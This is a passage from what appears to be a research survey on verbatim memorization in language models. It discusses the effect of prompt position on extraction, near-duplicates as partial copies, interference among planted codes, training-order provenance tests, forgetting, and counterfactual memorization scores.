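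These prompts came from the start of the window. When Xu and colleagues skipped the first tokens of a passage and prompted with the text that followed, the models reproduced far less. A longer prompt made up for some of the loss but never all of it. Larger models were no more robust, and with 64 or 128 tokens skipped, the 3-billion-parameter model reproduced slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter one.

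Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models using the first tokens in the window as a cue for retrieving the rest. Every window also began with a marker for the start of a document, which could have been the cue instead. To check, they trained another 1-billion-parameter model that could not use the marker. It reproduced about as much as before from the start of the passage, so the text was a sufficient cue without the marker.

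The position of the prompt may also explain a disagreement about prompt length. Carlini and colleagues extracted more from GPT-Neo with longer prompts, but Xu and colleagues' two smaller models reproduced the most after short prompts when the prompt came from the start of the window. Training programs often join documents and cut the result into windows, so a passage can begin anywhere in a window. A test on a model trained this way will usually use passages from later in the window, where Xu and colleagues also found that longer prompts help.

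They then tried to prevent extraction by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each planted passage with excerpts from other books. The rest of the passage appeared as many times as before, but after different text. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model's results on the altered and unaltered passages. Each test used a 500-token prompt and a 500-token continuation. "Overlap" is the share of the true continuation that the output contains in the right order, and unrelated passages score about 0.18.

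| Copies | Unaltered: perplexity | Unaltered: overlap | First part replaced: perplexity | First part replaced: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 0.185 | 82.2 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 0.191 | 12.8 | 0.179 |
| 64 | 1.02 | 0.888 | 3.7 | 0.184 |
| 128 | 1.01 | 0.965 | 3.6 | 0.181 |

After 128 copies in the middle of the window, the model's output overlapped with the original text no more than any two passages overlap. But perplexity fell from 82.2 to 3.6, which is strong evidence of memorization. Similarly, after 8 copies of the unaltered passages, perplexity had already fallen to 3.4 while the overlap had barely changed. By either measure, 128 copies in the middle had about as much effect as 8 copies at the start. The comparison is rough, since perplexity differed fivefold between the two settings even with one copy.

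The model may have stored the displaced passages weakly, or it may have stored them well but lacked the right cue. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and perplexity doesn't help because Xu and colleagues calculated it after the same prompts. A tester could put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt, to match the training conditions, and see whether extraction improves.

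A model can memorize texts that do not always appear at the start of the window. Hubble planted its texts at varying positions, and its larger model began to reproduce Wikipedia passages once the training data contained 16 copies of each. One relevant difference is that a marker separated each Hubble text from its neighbours, while nothing marked where the repeated part of a displaced passage began.

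### Near-duplicates as partial copies

All these counts include only exact copies. In ordinary web data, many texts also have near-duplicates, and a model can memorize a text from those alone. After Liu and colleagues deleted the exact copies of certain sequences and retrained their models, the models still completed about 40% of those sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the procedure with 1,000 sequences, and the share was 74.4%, perhaps partly because so many of those sequences were boilerplate.

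Liu and colleagues took a random selection of the sequences that their models could still complete and searched the training data for similar texts. They found near-duplicates of every one. Like Cooper and colleagues, they regard such sequences as training data in practice. By that standard, exact matching undercounts exposure.

Planting near-duplicates makes it possible to measure how much each one contributes to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 books, each containing ten versions of a 100-token text. They then scored how well the model's loss distinguished planted texts from similar unplanted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. When nine of the ten versions had 4 tokens replaced, the score was 0.87, and with 32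 tokens replaced it was still 0.68.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) later converted such scores into numbers of exact copies. They trained four released models further on data with planted texts, and found how many exact copies would give the same score as a set of near-duplicates. They divided that number by the number of near-duplicates to get $\rho$, the value of one near-duplicate measured in exact copies. An exact copy has $\rho=1$, and a text that contributes nothing has $\rho=0$. The values below are for GPT-Neo 1.3B and texts of 100 tokens.

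| Change to the copy | Value in exact copies ($\rho$) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with likely alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
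| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The values for replaced tokens were similar in the other three models. Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 random, usually nonsensical token replacements was worth 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any paraphrase. Paraphrases that kept more four-token phrases from the original were worth more.

Near-duplicates can outnumber exact copies in real data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each in SlimPajama, a public dataset from which its developers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 near-duplicates that differed by at most 14 edits, which their experiments value at 0.6 to 1.0 of a copy. If these values simply add up, then

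$$\text{effective copies}=n_{\text{exact}}+\sum_j\rho_j$$

lies between $1{,}000+0.6\times4{,}000=3{,}400$ and 5,000. The sum is only an estimate, since the planted sets were far smaller and each extra copy may add less than the one before. Many near-duplicates come from templates. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, differ in little more than the name and a few figures.

The surveys of released models therefore understate how often models were trained on some texts. In the Pile, the dataset behind GPT-Neo and Pythia, the earlier study found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had a near-duplicate with no more than 4 tokens replaced. For 10% of them, there were as many near-duplicates as exact copies. A text listed in a survey with two copies may have had the effect of four or more.

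This seems to conflict with Prashanth and colleagues' finding that sequences with few exact copies were no more likely to be memorized if they had many similarly worded texts. Where the versions differ may partly explain the conflict. In the planted sets, the replaced positions were random, so with 10 tokens replaced, about nine in ten versions agreed at any given position. But translations of a Bible verse tend to differ at the same few words. Training on them can raise the probability of most of the text and still leave the model uncertain at those words, which prevents an exact match.

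Liu and colleagues tried to teach models a text without including it in the training data, and their results fit this explanation. They took texts too recent to be in the training data of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, created up to 2,000 altered versions of each, and fine-tuned models on the altered versions. Even a model with half a billion parameters completed the original word for word when each version had about half its tokens replaced at random. The replacements varied, so the original token was still by far the most common one at each position. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked.

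Splitting the text into 25-token pieces, padded with random tokens, mostly failed to make the model memorize it. When Shilov and colleagues measured memorization by loss, however, 20-token pieces scattered through the training data contributed 0.48 times as much as an intact copy. A model can learn each piece well and still fail to predict which piece comes next.

Varied wording can help a model memorize facts. Wei and colleagues also trained models on different paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high copy counts, the larger of these models was better at giving personal details from the name alone than the model trained on identical copies. Removing duplicate wording therefore does not necessarily remove the private information.

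### Why one exposure is rarely enough

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argued that memorization from a single exposure is mostly an illusion. About 6% of the sequences in their sample that Pythia 6.9B had memorized seemed to be very rare in its training data. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts with different spacing, punctuation or wording. Another 17% continued a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined common phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on the sequence could already produce it.

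Huang and colleagues also directly tested how much a model memorizes from a single exposure. They resumed the training of Pythia models from a saved checkpoint, put a new 256-token text in the first batch, and measured the longest stretch the model could reproduce over the next 200 updates. With 128 passages per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 12 tokens on average, and it reproduced fewer with larger batches. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The setup made memorization easier in one respect, because the researchers restarted the optimizer, which they say gives the first few batches an unusually large effect.

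Texts with their tokens shuffled into random order were harder to memorize. After one exposure, the models reproduced about 5 tokens of a shuffled text. After 20 or 40 exposures, they reproduced longer stretches of ordinary text than of shuffled text in all but one comparison. However, the perplexity of the shuffled texts they memorized had fallen faster. Which kind of text a model memorizes better therefore depends on whether the tester measures final output or improvement.

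Xu and colleagues also found that long passages need repetition to be reproduced verbatim, but neither experiment rules out rare exceptions. If none of 500 passages is reproduced, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. In a training set with billions of passages, even a far lower rate would affect many of them. A single exposure can also have effects short of verbatim reproduction, as Hubble's benchmark questions show.

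### When planted texts affect one another

The lottery isolates the effect of a text's own copies only if other planted texts leave its score unchanged. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found large effects of this kind in fine-tuning. They planted examples in which the model's response contained a random code, then hid the code and checked how highly the model ranked it among all the alternatives. Their measure, exposure, is

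$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true code})$$

Among 10,000 four-digit codes, a rank of 5,000 gives an exposure of 1, and first place gives the maximum of 13.29.

The clearest test used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images as well as text. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept one set of codes fixed, along with their copy counts and positions in training, and then added other codes with 8 and 16 copies each. For GPT-OSS-20B, a text model, they compared runs in which every code had four copies with runs that mixed low and high counts. The table lists the median exposures as approximate ranks.

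| Model | Copies of the code | Rank without high-count codes | Rank with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | 1,160 of 20,000 | 157 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 | 20 of 20,000 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 970 of 10,000 | 1 |

Under interference theory, we would expect the opposite, since the added examples begin similarly but continue with different codes. The added examples may have taught the model the general task of recalling a code from the details around it, which made each code easier to learn. Whatever the cause, an auditor who plants many codes at once could conclude that four copies are enough for extraction, even though four copies would produce almost no memorization in a run without the other codes.

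The number of copies predicts memorization only when the text contains something that the model cannot get from the context. If the code was visible in the input during training, the models learned to copy it and barely associated it with anything else. GPT-OSS-20B trained on 64 copies of such examples had a median exposure below 1.2 once the code was hidden. When the code was missing from the training input, the median reached the maximum by 16 copies. Results generally fell in between when the input contained the code in an encoded form, such as binary digits. This fits the way training works, because a token that the model can already predict by copying has almost no loss and so causes almost no change in the parameters.

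Wei and colleagues checked for interactions among the copyright, privacy and benchmark texts by training three 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one of these types. The results matched those of the model trained with all three. *Train Once, Answer All*, which ran ten experiments in one training run, used a check that needed less compute: it briefly trained a checkpoint on the data from one experiment and measured the outcomes of the others. It found no significant interactions among the experiments it could test this way, but clear ones among benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

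These checks compare different kinds of text, but the strongest effects in the fine-tuning study were among examples of the same kind. Hubble's biographies share one template, so the ones planted 256 times may have made the ones planted once or four times easier to memorize. Planting some WinoGrande questions lowered accuracy on the WinoGrande questions that the lottery left out, which is direct evidence that planted texts can affect others in the same collection. The effect on the biographies may be small, because pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens differs greatly from a short fine-tuning run. Training a model with only the low-count biographies would show how large it is.

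## Evidence on when in training a text was seen

In the main Hubble models, the copies of a planted text appeared at random points throughout training. In theory, timing should matter, but the effect could go either way. Later updates erode what a text left in the parameters, which favours late texts, while a falling learning rate makes late updates smaller, which favours early ones. Findings seem to conflict on whether order matters at all. In 2023, the developers of Pythia concluded that it has little effect on which sequences a model memorizes. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University found that models give slightly higher probabilities to texts from later in training, consistently enough to identify which published model another model was derived from.

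### The Pythia order test

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, expected a model to memorize more of the text it sees late in training, because it has had less time to work that text into its general representations. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether the output matched the next 32. They then counted the memorized sequences in each consecutive batch of 512, keeping the original training order.

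If memorized sequences turn up at random and at a constant rate, these counts follow a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^ke^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

where $k$ is the count for a batch and $\lambda$ the average count. Biderman and colleagues compared the two with a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the observed counts and sets them against the values that the distribution predicts. The fit was very good for the 12-billion-parameter model, with and without deduplication. They concluded that developers cannot reduce memorization by moving sensitive texts to the beginning or end of training.

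The plot is a weak test of order because sorting the counts discards the order of the batches, so a trend can appear only as extra spread. Pythia 12B memorized about 1.62% of its training sequences, or 8.3 per batch of 512. If the rate had risen steadily from 7.5 per batch at the start of the run to 9.1 at the end, the variance of the counts would be about 8.5 instead of 8.3. That would widen their spread by 1.3%, which is too small a change to see on a plot.

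Comparing the two halves of the run would be a far more sensitive test. The model memorized about 2.4 million of the run's 146 million sequences. With the trend above, the second half would contain about 114,000 more memorized sequences than the first, whereas chance would typically produce a difference of about 1,500. The Poisson fit therefore rules out large swings but not a moderate trend.

Repeated texts also make the effect of recency harder to detect. Prashanth and colleagues found that only 13% of the sequences memorized by the deduplicated 12-billion-parameter model had five or fewer copies and no simple pattern. Most of the others had many copies spread throughout training, and the order test counts both early and late copies as memorized. If recency raised the memorization rate by 20% for the 13% alone, the overall rate would rise by less than 3%.

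### A provenance test based on training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the effect of training order to test whether one model was derived from another. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain under the new text.) A developer who has published a model may suspect that another company's chatbot is a fine-tuned version of it. If models retain late texts better, a chatbot derived from the developer's model should better retain the texts that came late in the original training run. The test has four steps.

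1. Draw a random sample of $n$ texts from the original training data and note each text's position in the run.
2. Obtain the log-probability that the suspected model gives each text.
3. Subtract the log-probability under a reference model that is known to be independent of the run. This step is optional, but it removes much of the variation due to some texts being easier to predict.
4. Rank the texts by this score and by position, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

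The measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$ and there are no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_id_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It equals 1 if the rankings agree completely, and it is close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The test's guarantee comes from the fact that the developer shuffled the data before training, which made every order equally likely. If the suspected model is independent of the run, the true order is related to the model's scores no more closely than any other shuffle is. One can therefore shuffle the positions $m$ more times and calculate a correlation $\rho_j$ for each shuffle. The true correlation is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the combined ranking, so

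$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with }\rho_j\ge\rho}{m+1}$$

is an exact p-value: for an independent model, the probability of a value of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$. This is the same argument that Cooper and colleagues use when they rank a candidate among controls, but here the controls are other orders of the same texts, so they match perfectly. It holds even if the other company trained on exactly the same texts, because nothing would connect the texts it memorized best with late positions in someone else's shuffle.

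Very small p-values would take an enormous number of shuffles. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead used a standard formula, which converts the correlation into a quantity with a known distribution:

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 across 1,000 texts gives a $t$ of 0.3 and a p-value of 0.38, which is no real evidence of a relationship. The same correlation across a million texts gives a $t$ of 10 and a p-value of about $10^{-23}$.

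The study tested 41 models that others had derived from Pythia and OLMo models by fine-tuning, preference training or averaging several sets of parameters. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six. Four of the six exceptions came from Pythia models, and all four had 1.4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had badly damaged three of these four, raising their loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. Using a reference model reduced the number of texts required by about a factor of ten, and the reference that worked best had trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

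The order of the first pass through the data remained detectable long after that pass. For an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, a test for this order still gave a p-value below $10^{-10}$ after 544 billion further tokens in a new order. For a later version, the p-value was below $10^{-4}$ after 2.3 trillion further tokens, though the test used four times as many query tokens. Larger models retained more of the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested late Pythia checkpoints on the order of earlier data and obtained much lower p-values for the model with 6.9 billion parameters than for those with 1.4 billion or fewer.

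They also tried to identify a model from its output alone. In one version of the test, they counted eight-token phrases that the output shared with each training batch, and correlated the counts with the order of the batches in training. For text from Pythia 6.9B, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of output and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After the model had trained for another 43,000 updates, even 19.2 million tokens gave no significant result.

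The other version compares the probability of the output under the original model with its probability under models that repeated the last part of training in a different order. It needs much less text. A small trial was possible because the OLMo 2 developers had released three checkpoints trained on different shuffles of the same final 50 billion tokens. With 640 tokens of output, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

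### Average shifts and exact reproduction

The Pythia counts and the provenance test are compatible. For a small correlation $\rho$, the later of two random training texts has the higher score with probability roughly $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\rho}{3}$, which is 53% at a correlation of 0.1 and 50.03% at 0.001. Shifts of this size are detectable over a million texts, even if they move few texts across the threshold of 32 correct tokens in a row. Pythia 12B cannot reproduce about 98% of its training sequences, and the correlation could come almost entirely from those.

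In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman and colleagues now consider the original hypothesis confirmed, citing Kuditipudi and colleagues and a 2024 study by Lesci and colleagues. The provenance results confirm it for probabilities, but they don't establish that Pythia reproduces more of its late training texts word for word. Counting the memorized single-copy sequences by their position in training would test this directly.

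### Texts planted in one part of the run

The effect is much larger for planted texts. Wei and colleagues trained six more Hubble models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens and inserted the planted texts during only part of each run. For two models, that part was the first or second half of training, and for the other four it was one of the quarters.

The final model had not memorized texts whose copies all came in the first quarter of training, even those with 256 copies. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than the corresponding main Hubble model, which was trained with the copies spread over the whole run, and the researchers could extract more of the texts.

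Wei and colleagues took two measurements every 2,000 updates: the log-probability of Wikipedia passages planted in 256 copies each, and how often the model preferred the planted version of a sentence to a paraphrase. In all four quarter models, both measures rose while the model was seeing the copies, peaked at the last copy and then declined.

The four quarter models received their copies at the same density, so the differences among them reflect timing. Differences from the main model could also reflect density, because fitting the copies into a quarter of the run puts them four times as close together. The curves don't show whether weight decay or interference caused the forgetting.

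One reason for the contrast with the provenance test is that most texts in a shuffled training set have few copies. A single exposure leaves only a weak memory, so there is little to forget. Texts with many copies leave a strong memory, but in a shuffled run their last copy usually appears late. If $c$ copies fall at random points, the last one comes on average at a fraction $c/(c+1)$ of the run, which is 50% for one copy, 80% for four and 94% for sixteen. Part of the measured advantage of repeated texts therefore comes from recency. The timed Hubble runs are informative because they separate the number of copies from how recently the last one was seen.

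### Forgetting curves that level off

In 2022, before Hubble, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues studied forgetting by inserting a batch of new text once into partly trained models and then resuming normal training. They reported in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that the share of the batch's tokens a model predicted correctly fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level for larger models. Part of this difference may not be memory, since larger models also predict unseen text better. The provenance test also supports the conclusion that larger models remember more, and it avoids this problem because a text's predictability is unrelated to its place in a random training order.

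A curve that levels off may also explain why *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any forgetting. The researchers selected sequences that occurred once, early in the training of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two models with public training data. To exclude simple patterns, they kept only sequences that a compression program could not shrink below 80% of their original length. They prompted successive checkpoints with 32 tokens and counted the token edits needed to turn the output into the true 64-token continuation.

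The count fluctuated for individual sequences, but its average showed no trend between updates 10,000 and 43,000 of the Pythia run. The model's output moved towards the true text as often as away from it, and the fluctuations did not accumulate as they would in a random walk. The model failed to reproduce some sequences at one checkpoint but reproduced them at a later one, although it had not trained on them again. Duan and colleagues infer that such "latent" memories persist in the parameters, and report that adding random noise to the parameters can also recover them.

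The flat average is compatible with forgetting. The first checkpoint analysed may come thousands of updates after the model saw a given text, when the quick initial forgetting is already over. The great majority of the sequences were also never memorized, and these dominate the average.

The sequences that became reproducible again may not have been unique either. One published example is an automatic reply from a bot in an Ubuntu support channel, and another is a blog's disclaimer about product claims. Such boilerplate circulates in many versions. Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis without sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training text, but that filter misses versions with small changes every few words. Training on these near-duplicates could make a text reproducible again without any latent memory of the original.

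### The learning rate and forgetting without weight decay

*Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on what causes forgetting, although its training examples are not prose. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to serve as a search index. Given a query such as "nyt connections", the model outputs two tokens that together identify one web page out of up to 201 million. Each training example pairs a query with a page's two tokens, so the model has to memorize a largely arbitrary code. They used no weight decay, so old updates did not fade.

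They measured how much training followed an example by adding up the learning rates of all later updates:

$$\Lambda_s=\sum_{t=s+1}^{T}\eta_t$$

where $s$ is the update that used the example and $T$ the last update of the run. In a set of controlled runs, they trained models on 2, 8 or 32 million pages. Each page had two queries, and the model trained on each of them exactly twice, in random order and mostly at a constant learning rate. What a model retained about the first identifier token declined as $\Lambda$ increased, along nearly the same curve for all three numbers of pages.

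Fading alone would not cause a decline in this setting. Interference from later updates can explain the observed decline, as Xu and colleagues conclude, but so can minimizer drift, a shift in the parameter values that best fit an old example. The models had already learned the task on other pages, so the early examples were not at a disadvantage from being shown to an untrained model.

Forgetting depended on the number of updates and their learning rates, not on the number of examples. Xu and colleagues varied the batch size from half to four times the original and scaled the learning rate in proportion. At a given $\Lambda$, the share of the memory that survived was nearly the same across batch sizes.

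The same runs bear on whether dilution comes from less capacity per text or from more updates after each copy, which Hubble left open. Going from 8 to 32 million pages lowered what the models retained about the first token by 0.09 to 0.67 nats, the unit of loss. When Xu and colleagues compared only examples followed by the same amount of training, retention rose by 0.12 nats, averaged over five model sizes. In these runs, additional examples weakened the memory of earlier ones by coming after them, not by using up capacity. The 4-billion-parameter index was also far from full, storing an estimated 0.66 bits per parameter, compared with about 3.6 in Morris and colleagues' experiments. Dilution in pretraining may have the same cause, but nobody has made this matched comparison there.

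A late position helps only if the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn the example. Xu and colleagues compared two runs on the same examples in the same order. For one group of examples, the learning rates of all later steps added up to about the same total in both runs, but the rate when the model saw the group was 79% of the peak in one run and 35% in the other. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points in the first run and 0.3 in the second. The model learned almost nothing from examples it saw at the very end of the run, when the rate was 20% of the peak or less.

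A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero and a text's initial effect is proportional to the rate at that point. Suppose also that forgetting halves the effect each time $\Lambda$ grows by a fixed amount, and that a text from the very first update goes through $H$ halvings by the end. If a fraction $r$ of the run remains when the model processes a text, the learning rate is $r$ times its peak and a fraction $r^2$ of the total learning rate is still to come. Then

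$$\text{retention}\propto r\times2^{-Hr^2}$$

which is highest at $r=1/\sqrt{2H\ln2}$, or at the start of the run if that value exceeds 1.

| Halvings over the whole run ($H$) | Best position for retention |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | At the start |
| 1 | 15% of the way through |
| 4 | 58% |
| 10 | 73% |

The same mechanism can therefore favour early texts in a short run and late texts in a long one. The halving rule is assumed rather than fitted to the measurements, but it reproduces the pattern Xu and colleagues describe, in which models best retain texts seen late in training but before the learning rate gets too low.

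The size of the advantage in full training runs is uncertain. In one round of training, the model gave the right page for 45.3% of queries from the final phase, when the learning rate was falling, and for 30.0% of earlier queries. When Xu and colleagues sampled queries in proportion to clicks, the difference shrank to 1.8 points, which is within the noise. Popular queries recur more often, so the timing of any one exposure probably matters less for them. Another round, in which the learning rate fell over 74% of the updates, showed no difference.

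### When models absorb text most readily

How much a model absorbs from a text can differ from how much it retains at the end of training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* states that models absorb the most from text 10% to 20% of the way through training, citing *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024).

Duan and colleagues tested checkpoints of the deduplicated Pythia models with membership inference. At each checkpoint, they compared members from the latest 100 updates, so that all were equally recent, with a fixed set of non-members. Scores began near chance, rose rapidly over the next few thousand updates and then gradually declined. One pass through these data takes about 99,000 updates and the whole run takes 143,000, so 10% of either is at least 9,900 updates. The description suggests that scores peaked somewhat before the 10%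 to 20% range.

The cause of the peak is unclear. Duan and colleagues suggest that early in training the model has processed little data for its size and tends to overfit. Biderman and colleagues point to a balance between unused capacity, which shrinks during training, and competence in the language, which grows. The learning rate alone may explain the pattern, since it also rises at the start of a run and then declines, and in the index experiments models learned more from examples when the rate was higher.

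*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* also reports that later checkpoints memorize new sequences more readily, which is hard to reconcile with a peak so early in the run. Even if the peak is real, a model may not retain what it absorbs then. Hubble's final model had not memorized the texts planted in the first quarter of the run, which includes the 10% to 20% range.

Duan and colleagues' test stayed near chance throughout for one model, the deduplicated Pythia 2.8B. Kuditipudi and colleagues found no correlation between this model's probabilities and the order of the deduplicated data, but they did find one with the order of the original data, at a p-value of about $10^{-60}$. The developers had apparently trained the model on the original data and mislabeled it. That would explain the near-chance results, because the texts that Duan and colleagues took to be recent would not have been recent for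 this model.

### Traces of training order in activations

A model's internal activations can also carry information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions and answers about famous people. They replaced each of 16,000 names with a random alias, so the model could not draw on pretraining, and assigned each person to one stage.

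They then gave the final model a new type of question about each alias and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six stages lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could tell people in the first stage from people in the last with over 90% accuracy when tested on people it had not been trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones, as expected if forgetting is fast at first and then slows. After further fine-tuning, the model could name the stage of an alias with about 80% accuracy.

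The result does not depend on the content of the stages, because probes did no better than chance when Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all the data from the start. Differences in loss, activation size or the model's confidence did not fully explain the result either.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the activations track recency. When they trained the model again on the data from one earlier stage, that stage moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so its position does not show when the model first processed the data. But the retraining sometimes also reversed the order of other stages, whose data had not been repeated.

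In the other test, they trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together. This made all the data equally recent, so a signal that recorded only recency should have disappeared. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63% but remained above chance. An average of all exposure times also fits the result poorly, because the datasets' averages should have kept converging throughout the 30 epochs, but accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few.

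The line may partly measure how strongly the model learned something. Data the model had never processed lay at the opposite end from the most recent data, and training on one stage for 15 epochs instead of 5 moved that stage's data further towards the recent end. In the main experiment, every stage had the same number of epochs, so recency and strength rose together. Giving an early stage many more epochs than a late one would separate them, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect a large enough difference to reverse the two stages' order.

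## Comparing models trained with and without a text: the effect of rarity

Counterfactual memorization is the difference in performance on a text between models that trained on it and models that did not. It is highest for rare and unusual texts, whereas surveys of released models find that most texts a model can reproduce have many copies in the training data and use common words. These results are compatible because the studies measure different things and define "rare" differently.

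### One set of models for every text

The effect of a single text is hard to measure by training one model with it and one without it, because two runs on identical data also differ by chance, usually by more than that effect. Averaging over many runs would reduce this noise, but measuring the effect of every example in a dataset of 50,000 with a standard error of 0.1 would take about five million runs.

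Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided most of this cost by training each model on a random share $r$ of the data and using the same models to score every example. If $t$ is the number of models and $p$ is the smaller of $r$ and $1-r$, the expected squared error of a score is at most about

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}$$

The typical error does not depend on the number of examples. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 image classifiers on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs. With $p=0.3$, the typical error is at most 0.035, for scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1.

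Methods that avoid full retraining lose information. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network on each subset, they could not detect the memorized examples. Tiwari and colleagues compared their test for common text, which requires no retraining, with counterfactual scores for 50 Wikipedia passages. The correlation was 0.71, so their test accounts for about half of the variance in the counterfactual scores.

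### A licence notice and an unusual article

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 copies of a software licence and one copy of an article in capital letters. Each model trains on a random half of the data. The figures below are invented. Performance is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens.

| | Licence | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in the dataset | 1,000 | 1 |
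| Probability per token, trained with this copy | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Probability per token, trained without this copy | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual score | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Chance of generating 50 tokens exactly | 61% | 1 in 120 billion |

The licence scores zero because even the models trained without this copy had about 500 others in their training data. Yet it is far easier to extract than the article, which has a high score even though sampling would almost never reproduce 50 tokens of it.

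If the experimenter withheld all copies of the licence at once, and the models trained without them gave its tokens a probability of 0.45, the licence would score 0.54, higher than the article.

### Early results on images and text

Feldman and Zhang also trained 2,000 models on subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images included atypical photographs, outliers and mislabelled ones. Removing that 32% lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points.

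They then searched for pairs in which a memorized training image had a large effect on the model's accuracy on a test image. They found 1,641 pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 depended strongly on only one training image. Feldman's theorem predicts this pattern, in which memorizing the only example of a rare kind helps with new examples of that kind. The overall benefit was modest, however, since removing the memorized images lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points more than removing random ones.

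*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* applied the design to news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia in 2021. The researchers took about 2.1 million documents from each source and trained 400 models per source, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. The models had about 112 million parameters, and the researchers measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly.

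For news articles, average accuracy was 47.6% on training documents and 31.1% on new ones, so a typical score was about 0.16. An announcement entirely in capital letters scored 0.65. A recipe and a page that mixed English with Arabic both scored 0.58, and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two stock option notices that followed the same template scored below 0.04.

Texts with rare tokens, such as foreign words, tended to have high scores, as they do in machine translation. But the hardest texts scored low because the models predicted them badly even after training on them, so the highest scores went to texts of intermediate difficulty.

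About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between an article's counterfactual score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. In extraction tests, by contrast, models are more likely to reproduce a text that has more near-duplicates. Near-duplicates lower the counterfactual score because they also help the models that trained without the text.

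The researchers also measured how training on one article changed accuracy on new articles. For most new articles, no single training article had much effect. When one did, it was often nearly identical to the new article. For example, training on one website's copy of a news agency report about Pope Benedict raised accuracy on another website's copy by 12 percentage points. Articles with scores above 0.4 had less effect, and the researchers suggest that many of them were low-quality text with little useful content. The results give only weak support to the long-tail argument for language models, because memorizing an article helped mainly with other versions of the same article.

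### When the reference model gets worse

These language models trained for 60 epochs, and their accuracy on new documents began to fall after about the fifth. From then on, models trained without a text get worse at predicting it as training continues. This decline alone can raise the text's counterfactual score, even if the models trained on the text have stopped improving.

Ghosh and colleagues proposed contextual memorization to avoid this problem. They use as the reference the lowest loss that the model trained without the text reaches at any epoch. If $L_e$ is the loss on the text at epoch $e$ after training with it, and $L'_e$ the loss after training without it, their two scores are

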